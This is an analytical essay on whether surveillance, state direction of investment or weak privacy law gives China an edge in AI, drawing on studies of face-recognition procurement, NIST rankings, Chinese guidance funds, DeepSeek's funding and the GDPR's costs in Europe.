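Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked why local governments bought the technology and whether it worked. They used an international database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts. Police and other security agencies bought more face-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the three months after an episode in their area.

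A booming city might have both more protests and more money for AI, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to go out and protest but has no obvious direct connection with a police department's software budget. When they looked only at the variation in unrest that weather could predict, they found a similar increase in purchases.

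They also used weather to test whether the technology suppressed protest. Weather that would normally lead to more unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures where public security agencies had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible rather than some general feature of modern, well-equipped places. Agencies that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer police, with a larger share of the hires in skilled desk jobs.

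The purchases also benefited the suppliers. Two years after its first contract from a public security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, including commercial software. The increase of ten is much larger than the 1.9 in the earlier study because it covers all kinds of software and reflects everything that came with the contract, including the money. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts lost out, and some sign that they gained.

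MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes the result as a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and its use adds to the country's capacity for innovation. This runs against an older expectation among economists that autocracies stifle invention because inventors fear that the state will take what they create. But the researchers do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI, or that its AI innovation comes mainly from repression. They also describe the new products as generally small inventions and acknowledge that they infer the political motive from the timing of the contracts.

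### How far the findings reach

Both studies count products, and a registered product could be a major advance or a routine adaptation for one more customer. The economists offer some indirect evidence of quality. Companies with more software had higher market values. The earlier result also held for video face recognition, which is more demanding than matching still pictures. The exports suggest foreign customers thought the products worth buying. None of this measures how often the software recognises the right person.

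The studies also cover only facial recognition, an industry that suits the argument unusually well. Beraja and colleagues suggest that satellite images and health records might have similar effects, because governments hold so much of both. That seems plausible, but they did not test it, and police video would do little to improve a language model.

Every company in the sample is Chinese, which is a more serious limitation for the race narrative. The studies show that a Chinese company with more police data releases more software than one with less, but they don't compare either with an American, Japanese or European competitor. Such a competitor might have data from another source, better researchers, or algorithms that need fewer examples. The Chinese state also subsidises AI companies directly, so even a clear Chinese lead would not by itself show that data caused it. The studies leave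 open whether surveillance states and societies with weaker privacy norms have an advantage in AI.

The findings give even less support to the privacy claim. The valuable data in these studies came from the state, through contracts with the police. If the United States repealed every limit on what apps and shops may do with their customers' data, American companies would still not receive footage from public cameras. American governments would have to install far denser camera networks and let contractors reuse the footage, or at least the algorithms trained on it. That is a much larger change than the one Mark Zuckerberg asked the Senate for in 2018.

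Beraja and colleagues themselves warn that government use of AI can infringe civil liberties and that collecting and providing data can violate privacy. They say that judging such a policy requires measuring these harms as well as the benefits, and add that giving data to selected companies may discourage new competitors. The companion study found a concrete example of such harm, as the purchases that led to new software also made it harder for people to protest.

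### How the companies rank

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares Chinese and foreign companies, which these studies do not. According to its *Face Technology Evaluations*, NIST independently tests commercial and prototype systems to help US government and law enforcement agencies decide how to use them. In one-to-one tests, a system checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. In one-to-many tests, it searches for a face in a large collection, as the police might do with a picture of a suspect.

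In September 2019 no country dominated the one-to-many tests. Microsoft and the Japanese company NEC came first in several categories, and the Chinese companies Yitu and SenseTime were at or near the top in others, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. Chinese companies were especially strong over the next few years. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* shows that in August 2020 seven of the ten best entries in the one-to-one test were Chinese, including the leader, Deep Glint. The other three came from the Netherlands, Russia and the United States.

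SenseTime had the best overall result in the one-to-many test of November 2021. Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing* also reports a strong first entry from Clearview AI, an American company that had built its collection of faces by copying photos from public websites. In April 2022, SenseTime and another Chinese company, CloudWalk, held the top two places, followed by America's Paravision and France's Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*.

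Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that by February 2023 CloudWalk was first in four one-to-many categories and SenseTime in two. But Idemia led on police photographs in a collection of 12 million, with 99.88 per cent of its matches correct, and NEC was best at recognising people from police photographs taken at least twelve years apart. These results fit the economists' description of Chinese companies as leading innovators in face recognition, and they partly ease the concern that the studies counted products of little value. They also show that the competition was close.

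After that, companies from other countries regained ground in the one-to-many tests. A year later NEC led in half the categories, with CloudWalk and SenseTime sharing the rest, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. In November 2024 NEC was first in four categories, including the search of 12 million police photographs, where Idemia came second, according to Biometric Update's *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard*.

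Chinese companies have stayed near the top in one-to-one matching. ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report* (2024) reported that Megvii was tied for first in March 2024. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed algorithms from CloudWalk, the American company Paravision and Slovakia's Innovatrics among the most accurate of more than 350. ROC, also American, had the fourth-lowest rate of missed matches on police photographs.

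The latest one-to-many result comes from a company's own announcement. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), the part of Idemia that makes biometric systems for governments, said it had come first in most of NIST's scenarios, including every type of search through police photographs. It also said it had cut its errors in the visa and border test by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no figures for competitors, so it doesn't show how far behind the Chinese companies were or whether they had submitted new algorithms.

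Rankings like these need some caution. NIST tests only what developers submit, so a company can fall in the table because it has stopped entering. When nearly every search succeeds, a customer may hardly notice the difference between systems several places apart. Changes to the tests can also affect scores. NIST (2021) noted that changing how it treated unsuitable images, such as faces in tattoos and on T-shirts, had reduced the measured rate of missed matches for all algorithms. It is therefore safer to compare companies within one edition of the test than to follow one company's score across several.

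The test photographs may also hide part of China's advantage. The main categories use police, visa and border pictures, most of them taken with the subject facing the camera. Chinese police footage might help more with recognizing people walking through a crowd at night, or Chinese faces in particular, and a ranking based on border photographs would not show that. Still, if a strong version of the data claim were true, Chinese companies would probably have pulled away from their competitors as their government installed more cameras, and in the one-to-many tests they did not.

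Idemia's record counts against the privacy claim, since the company is headquartered outside Paris, where the GDPR applies. But Idemia also supplies some 600 government agencies, and about 80 airports use NEC's face recognition. If either company can use what it learns from that work to improve its algorithms, it may be benefiting from the same mechanism that the economists found in China.

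## From 2020: What state direction has done for Chinese AI

The Chinese state helped its AI companies partly by buying face-recognition software. People who make the state-direction claim expect state direction to do much more. A large AI project needs chips, buildings, electricity and engineers at the same time, and a private company that secures three of these may wait years for the fourth. China's central government owns the biggest banks and grid companies, and local governments control the supply of land. Together they can arrange these resources in advance, lend at low rates, and accept losses that shareholders would not.

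Since 2022 the Chinese government has steered new data centres towards eight national hubs, several of them in western provinces with spare land and energy. The state is also a dependable customer. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the government buys $5.6 billion of AI of all kinds a year, and a public contract gives a start-up revenue before it has found a market. Beijing uses its Five-Year Plans to tell governors and bank managers what it wants for years ahead. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of Chinese AI before 2019, found wide agreement among experts that seemingly unlimited venture capital and government funding was one of the country's main assets.

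### Harari's argument and the reply

Yuval Noah Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) offers a more general reason to expect central direction to work. It describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. In the twentieth century, nobody could process that much information in one place fast enough to make good decisions, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one.

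He thinks AI could reverse this, because computers can process enormous amounts of information centrally and machine learning works better with more of it. He writes that a government would gain an immense advantage in medical research if it ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records. The concentration of information that used to handicap dictatorships "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century".

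Harari conflates two things that a central authority might do better: building algorithms and making decisions. An algorithm that spots hereditary disease does not help a ministry decide which chip factory to finance. His main comparison also mixes the data claim with the privacy claim. He compares a database with all the information on a billion people, collected without regard to privacy, with one that has partial information on a million people whose privacy the law protects. The bigger database would surely produce better algorithms, but perhaps mostly because it covers a thousand times as many people.

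Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, replied that autocracies have trouble getting honest data. Elections, newspapers and protests show a democratic government, however imperfectly, when a policy is failing. An autocrat suppresses much of that information and relies instead on numbers from officials, who have good reason to falsify them if their promotion depends on the result. China built an online system for reporting disease after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but when a new illness appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, the local authorities punished the doctor who raised the alarm and tried to keep the news from Beijing. A program that learns from falsified records repeats their errors and makes them look objective. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but the people they harm can complain in public and have some chance of a remedy.

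Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, admitted that these were "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect politically sensitive content. Because people on Weibo censor themselves, the model's training data includes little of what they might write in a crisis, when the censors need the model most. In Yang's simulations, adding more censored posts improved the model very little, while adding uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese speakers improved it a good deal.

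Yang's result is a counterexample to the idea that a state can make up for poor data by collecting more. But it concerns opinions, which people can hide. A street camera records people's faces even if they hide their opinions, which may be why face recognition helped Chinese police suppress protest. The argument is also more about governing than building AI. A government that misjudges the public mood can still build data centres quickly, and economists can study whether it picks the right companies to fill them.

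### How the state pays

Government guidance funds are the most important source of state money for young companies. Like other venture capital funds, they buy shares in start-ups in the hope that a few will grow enough to cover the losses from those that fail. A public agency usually makes the decisions and can veto an investment. The capital comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. Many funds must invest in their home region or in certain industries, and they often put money into other funds, which then choose the companies. Governments below the national level set up an average of 238 guidance funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but only about 115 a year since 2019, because the economy has slowed and the rules have tightened.

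According to *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, private investors want a profit, Beijing wants an advantage over other countries, and local leaders want promotion. Because the investments are technical, higher officials have a harder time checking what the funds are doing.

Established companies get subsidies including cash grants, tax cuts, cheap loans and public contracts at generous prices. Both ministries and villages give cash grants. Some cities also issue compute vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting computing power. The vouchers help start-ups that cannot afford their own chips and bring customers to local data centres, but they do not increase the country's supply of chips.

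The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, invests in that supply. The fund has financed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and the memory producer YMTC, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026). Its third phase raised $47 billion in 2024 to invest in chipmaking equipment and materials.

### What the venture funds got for their money

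Beraja, Peng and colleagues made the most detailed study of the guidance funds. They combined two commercial databases of investments with China's company register and followed the money through up to four layers of funds, because 73 per cent of it passed through at least one intermediary. They identified 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital by mid-2023. They estimated that the funds invested about as much each year as the United States spent on all its industrial policies.

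Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies. That was 23 per cent of their investment, only slightly more than the 21 per cent that private funds put into AI, despite the official enthusiasm for it. The economists defined AI broadly, searching companies' registered descriptions for words such as "robotics", "automation" and "big data". This gave them about 1.4 million AI firms, few of which can have been near the frontier.

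Beraja and colleagues counted the AI software that each company had produced before and after the investment. Beforehand, companies that attracted private funds had produced three times as much as companies that attracted government funds. Afterwards, the government-funded companies grew faster, by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023. Beraja and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the view that officials simply waste the money or give it to friends.

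However, the growth rate makes companies that start small look better. If one company goes from two programs to twelve and another from six to thirty, the first has grown by 500 per cent and the second by only 400 per cent, but the second has added more than twice as many programs. In the study, the companies with private backing still had the larger total output at the end.

Government funds also reached places that private investors neglected. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. China's restrictions on internal migration make it harder for founders there to move to where the investors are, so a local government fund may find good companies that nobody else has looked at. Companies with money from a fund in their home region went on to produce more software than those with money from elsewhere, but this was just as true of private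 funds.

Of the AI companies in the study, 4,115 received both government and private money, and the government invested first in 71 per cent of them. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. The economists infer that private investors treat the government fund's choice as information about the company. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* gives a less favourable account of the same sequence, in which abundant public money crowds out professional investors and pushes the expert private funds into later rounds, when it is easier to tell which start-ups are good.

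The data fit either account, because the study describes patterns without establishing their causes. A fund may have chosen companies that would have grown anyway, and state backing may have brought them public contracts. The databases may also include too many successful deals. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), adds that it is unclear whether the innovation justifies the size of the investment.

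### What subsidies did for productivity

The findings on cash subsidies are worse. Since 2007, every company listed on a Chinese stock exchange has had to report the direct subsidies it receives. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) used these reports, which show the total rising from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. The reports usually give a reason for the subsidy, such as a patent fee or new equipment. Assistants sorted 10,000 entries by hand, and the economists trained a language model to sort the rest, which it did with more than 88 per cent accuracy in tests.

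They then estimated each company's total-factor productivity, which is the part of its sales that its workers, capital and purchases do not explain. For company *i* in year *t*, the equation is:

y_it = α + β l_it + γ k_it + δ m_it + ε_it

Here y is sales, l is the number of workers, k is total assets and m is spending on materials and services, all as logarithms. The coefficients β, γ and δ measure how much sales rise with each input in that industry. The remainder, ε, is the productivity estimate. If two steelmakers have the same workforce, assets and purchases, the one that sells more has the higher ε.

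The economists used these estimates to test whether more productive companies received more money the next year, and whether companies became more productive in the year of a subsidy or the two years after it. They compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Less productive companies tended to receive more, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies for research or better equipment were not associated with higher productivity growth, though subsidies were associated with higher employment.

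According to SCCEI's summary *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a company's size best predicted whether it received a subsidy. It also notes that the gains in employment later faded, possibly because companies had adjusted their numbers to qualify. Interviews in three eastern cities suggest how that might happen. Consultants and managers told the economists that companies hire brokers to find subsidies and fill in the forms for a share of the proceeds. A manager may barely know which programme the money comes from, and is even less likely to change the business to suit it.

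Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. If officials use subsidies to rescue companies already in trouble, subsidies will correlate with falling productivity without having caused it. The study also leaves out cheap loans, tax cuts and unlisted companies, covers all industries rather than AI specifically, and ends in 2018. Its findings are compatible with the results for venture funds, since government grants to large listed companies are very different from government investments in start-up shares.

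The economists also describe earlier work by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur on Chinese shipbuilding, where subsidies greatly increased output and market share but did little for long-run profits or innovation. That might satisfy a government that wants shipyards for strategic reasons, but it is a less encouraging precedent for AI, where much of the race is about who makes the next advance. Japan is another precedent. In the 1980s American writers credited its rise to skilful industrial policy, and some wanted to "contain" Japan. Later research found that most government support had not gone to the industries or companies with the fastest productivity growth.

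### The crackdown of 2020–2022

State direction can also hold companies back. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The sale was about to raise more than $34 billion and would have been the largest of its kind ever. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance of online shopping.

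That July, within days of the ride-hailing company Didi's listing in New York, the internet regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later, the regulator fined Didi just over 8 billion yuan. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry in a few weeks.

Officials had reasons for much of this. Alibaba had been pressing merchants not to sell through its rivals, and competition authorities in Europe and the United States were also pursuing large technology companies. The Chinese campaign stood out for its speed and for how little a company could do to contest a decision. The targets included some of the companies that were supposed to give China its advantage in consumer data, and Alibaba was also one of the country's main private investors in AI. It is hard to say how much the campaign reduced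 AI research, because Covid lockdowns, a property slump and American chip controls came in the same years.

The crackdown suggests another reading of the venture fund results. Beraja and colleagues think that private investors follow government funds partly because a company's growth depends on official policy, which outsiders find hard to predict. To that extent, a government stake is valuable as a sign that the state is unlikely to turn against the company. An American start-up needs such a sign less, so some of the benefit that Chinese funds provide may only offset a risk that the state creates.

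By 2023 officials were promising to support private companies again. In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek's money

Liang founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Exame reports that the company had taken no outside capital before April 2026. By then it had been famous since January 2025, when its R1 model helped cause a one-day fall of about $600 billion in Nvidia's market value.

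The state then tried to buy into DeepSeek. In May 2026 the Big Fund, which had not publicly backed any developer of language models, was in talks to lead the company's first funding round. The round closed at more than $7.4 billion and valued DeepSeek at over $50 billion, according to *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. Liang himself invested about $3 billion. Another state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, had at one point planned to lead the round but invested about $150 million, or 2 per cent of the total.

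The state fund got better terms than anyone else, though. Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, leave it there for five years and give up any vote. The state fund alone invested directly, with voting rights and no lock-up, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report that Reuters could not independently verify. Liang still kept control. A later round raised nearly $16 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

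DeepSeek's origins count against the strong version of the state-direction claim. The state had nearly two thousand venture funds seeking promising AI companies, yet the Chinese laboratory that most alarmed Silicon Valley grew up without their money. Public investors followed a private one, which reversed the usual order. DeepSeek is only one company, and a defender of the claim can fairly reply that the state paid for the universities that trained many of its engineers and for the electricity network it runs on. But this is an argument for spending on education and infrastructure, which democracies also do, and has little to do with an authoritarian government's power to choose winners.

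DeepSeek's later history better supports a weaker claim, that the Chinese state can help a successful company expand. According to Exame, companies in the Big Fund's portfolio have tended to gain protection from regulators and customers with ties to the state. They also take on obligations. DeepSeek has already helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies make their products better at running large models, which serves Beijing's aim of self-sufficiency.

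### Who spends more

The United States is spending at least as much on AI as China, which one would not expect if China's advantage lay in the state's ability to mobilise money. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. A month later Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years, one of the largest commitments by any private Chinese company. Both were plans rather than expenditure, and Stargate's backers did not have all the money when they announced it. Still, the $500 billion was more than twice what China's government venture funds had put into AI companies of every kind since 2000.

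Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still showed the gap in private investment. After DeepSeek's first funding round, Mint reported that Chinese start-ups had little hope of matching the funds of many American ones. Even DeepSeek's valuation was a fraction of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Comparisons in dollars understate the Chinese effort to some extent, because construction is cheaper in China and state support through land, loans or discounted electricity is not counted as investment in AI. On the other hand, export controls keep the best chips out of reach, so Chinese money buys less than it might. Judging by spending, American capital markets have still mobilised more for AI than Chinese planners have. But American spending could also fall more quickly, perhaps sharply, if investors decided that AI would not be profitable, while a state with strategic aims could carry on.

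### What Beijing wants from AI

Beijing's published plans spread its money widely, though concentrating it on a single goal might make up for having less. In August 2025 the State Council launched the AI+ Initiative, asking ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The initiative has a target for adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but none for AGI.

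In October 2025 the Communist Party published its recommendations for the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026. The Party called for a full rollout of AI+ and wanted China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. It also asked for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology and a better supply of computing power, but it set no date for building AGI and did not describe a race to build it.

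Chinese officials use a term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, that can be translated as AGI. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to it in April 2023, soon after ChatGPT had attracted wide interest in China. The term can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as any large language model that handles many tasks. When English translators always choose the first meaning, they make Chinese policy sound more like OpenAI's mission statement than it may be.

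Some Chinese founders do aim to build AGI. Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek would keep pursuing it, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). State funds bought shares knowing this, so public money now supports a laboratory with goals well beyond the official targets. The funds may have invested for that reason, or because DeepSeek's cheap models are useful for AI+ and its engineers to Huawei.

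There is no public sign that Beijing has pooled the country's scarce chips for one project, as a state-run race to superhuman AI would require. DeepSeek would be an obvious candidate to run such a project, yet in 2026 it was raising private money, partly to expand its own computing infrastructure. According to Mint, it was probably also hoping to secure more Chinese computing power. Nobody outside the government can rule out a secret programme, but a large one would have to take chips from Alibaba, Tencent and the other companies that Beijing is counting on to put AI into factories and hospitals.

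## From 2021: What privacy law restricts and costs in Europe, the United States and China

China has a general privacy law, PIPL, with consent rules and heavy fines, while the United States still has no general federal privacy law. Yet people who expect an authoritarian state to win at AI cite freedom from privacy law, as well as central planning, as one of its advantages.

### What the GDPR requires of AI developers

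The GDPR applies to companies in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there, so a Chinese or American company whose chatbot has users in Paris has to comply. Names, email addresses and internet addresses count as personal data. Any large collection of web text contains many of these, even if the developer doesn't want them.

AI developers need one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is the best known, but developers cannot ask everyone who has appeared in a forum thread, so they tend to rely on another ground, "legitimate interest". European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that the company must precisely state a lawful and real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not override it. The company must do this case by case and carries the burden of proof. In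 December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal ground for training AI models, though not by default.

A company that collected data for one purpose may reuse it only for compatible purposes. A shop that holds addresses for deliveries, for example, cannot simply add them to a training set. The law also requires companies to use no more personal data than they need, which is awkward for AI developers because models usually improve with more data.

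The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data. It forbids the use of information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, and of biometric data that identifies people, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. The second may cover a patient's description of her own cancer on an open forum, but it does not cover what she writes there about her sister's health.

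People can object when a company relies on legitimate interest, and in many cases they can demand erasure. Deleting a post from a dataset is easy before training. Training slightly changes a vast number of values in the model, so afterwards there is no single place from which to remove the post. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without it, which may cost as much as the first training. Developers more often block certain outputs or leave the person's data out of the next model. Fines for serious breaches can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

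### Meta and its European users' posts

In May 2024, for example, Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train AI on their public posts from 26 June. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis, and users who objected had to fill in a form. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries. In mid-June, Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises the company because its European headquarters are in Dublin.

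Meta called the pause a setback for European innovation. In July it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. In September the licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models excluded companies and individuals in the EU. Meanwhile, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for the opinion that the board issued in December.

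In April 2025 Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May. It offered a simpler objection form and a longer notice period, and excluded private messages and minors' accounts from the training data. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, finding in a preliminary review that Meta's interest in training outweighed its users' interests, and Meta went ahead.

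The law therefore delayed Meta by about eleven months and let people object, but it did not keep the data from the company. It's difficult to know how the delay affected Meta's models. Meta already had the public posts of its users elsewhere, including Americans, to whom it offered no comparable right to object. Its Llama 4 models, which came out in April 2025, still disappointed many developers, while OpenAI and Anthropic had built stronger ones without owning a comparable social network. Meta argued that its models needed European posts to understand European languages, humour and local references. If so, European users of Meta's products lost the most from the delay.

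### The 20 per cent figure

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness that the GDPR has raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 per cent compared with American ones. This is the best-known number in the European debate, and it comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which used records from a large cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021.

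The records show how much data tens of thousands of firms stored each month and how much computing they used. The economists compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms in the same industries that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 25.7 per cent less data and used 15.4 per cent less computation, relative to the American firms.

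A fall in storage is not itself a cost. To estimate one, the economists modelled how firms combine data with computation. In simplified form, a firm that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose its ratio of data, D, to computation, C, as follows:

ln(D/C) = a − σ ln[(1 + λ) p_D / p_C]

Here p_D and p_C are the prices of storage and computation, and a reflects the firm's technology. The elasticity σ measures how readily a firm replaces one input with the other when their relative price changes. The term λ is the extra cost that the GDPR adds to each unit of data through security duties, record-keeping and the risk of fines. The economists first estimated σ from how firms responded to changes in cloud prices. Firms' choices shifted after the GDPR, and the economists attributed to λ the part of that shift that prices could not explain.

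The elasticity was low, ranging from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software, so firms cannot easily make up for missing data with more computation. Demirer and colleagues estimated the average λ at 22.4 per cent in the latest version of their study. Draghi used the 20 per cent estimate from an earlier version.

The same study shows how little this adds to a firm's total costs:

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total variable production costs |
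|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The figures in the last column are small because data accounts for only 23 per cent of firms' spending on data and computation, which is itself a small part of their total spending. Across all EU firms in these industries, the increase still comes to €18.1 billion a year.

Neither number is an estimate for AI laboratories. The study leaves out multinational companies, ends before ChatGPT's release, and does not measure effects on innovation or the benefits of privacy. The cost of data rose less for larger firms and for those that use computation more intensively. Companies training frontier models use computation extremely intensively, so their burden may be lighter than average, but the study includes no such companies. It also includes no Chinese firms. The 20 per cent is a gap between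 Europe and America, so people who quote it in an argument about China are making a comparison that the economists did not.

### Apps and venture capital

Other studies suggest that the GDPR has done more harm to new firms. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the entry of new ones then fell by half. Using a model of the market with and without the law, they estimated that it reduced both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third. The loss of new apps is the more worrying result for innovation, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed.

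A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control condition and omits an important variable. It suggests that other factors may explain the disappearances better and that the study probably overestimates them. A control group would be hard to find, since apps from all over the world have European users. But without one, it is difficult to separate the law's effects from those of other changes in the Play Store in spring 2018. The same problem affects the finding that fewer new apps appeared.

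The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture investment in EU technology firms before and after the GDPR took effect, using US deals as a comparison group. In the first version of their study, from 2018, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. That version covered only the first few months after the GDPR took effect, when investors knew least about how regulators would apply it, and some may have postponed deals rather than abandoned them.

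According to Demirer and colleagues, most research on the GDPR finds that it reduced data-driven activity, although one study found no short-term effect on internet infrastructure. Several studies also found that online advertising became more concentrated. A large company can spread its legal costs over more customers than a start-up can. These findings support part of the claim that privacy rules hold the West back, but the firms that gain when European start-ups struggle are often the American companies Google and Meta.

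### Late releases of language models

A newer complaint is that Europeans get AI products late. Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's legal landscape for delays to OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by the AI policy research centre GovAI, systematically counted such delays among 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

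Eleven per cent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for Britain. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain. Using public statements and other open sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data, and it affected images, sound and live video more than text. Other causes included shortages of compute and missing language support.

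Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, so the text of the law can't explain the difference between 11 and 7 per cent. The researchers think EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Their report has not had formal peer review, and a company has some incentive to blame regulators for a product that was not ready.

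Most of the delays did not keep Europeans from the best model. The EU once waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-performing model, but European developers could build applications with it from the first day. Delays also became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached Europe late because of European rules. GovAI suggests that by then American national security concerns may have become the greater barrier. US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable, which was widely available, and Mythos, which was restricted.

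*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, John Lidiard, who wants policymakers to count late access as a drawback when they design AI rules. Late access hurts European businesses that want to use AI, and therefore slows diffusion. But the four companies are American, and they built their models regardless of when they released them in Europe, so the delays do not show that European law makes any developer less able to build a model. A late release may even give a European competitor a few weeks without its strongest rival.

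### Capital, energy and market size

Privacy law is only one possible reason that Europe has few frontier developers of its own, and Draghi's report gives others. The EU attracts 5 per cent of global venture capital, compared with 52 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for China. Its industrial companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A start-up expanding from Lisbon to Warsaw faces a new language, tax rules and company law, although the GDPR gives it one set of privacy rules.

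For language models, capital is probably the most serious of these handicaps. Mistral, the leading French developer, trains competitive models under the GDPR. Its largest funding round by the autumn of 2025 raised €1.7 billion, while OpenAI had announced a $40 billion round in the spring of that year. Mistral could not have closed that gap by saving on privacy compliance, even if compliance cost it many times the average that Demirer and colleagues found for software firms.

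The timing also counts against privacy law as the main cause. American companies already dominated search, social networks and cloud computing in Europe before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Earlier privacy law could still have contributed, since the GDPR strengthened rules the EU had set in a 1995 directive. But Britain has had much the same rules and has done better than most EU countries at attracting AI investment.

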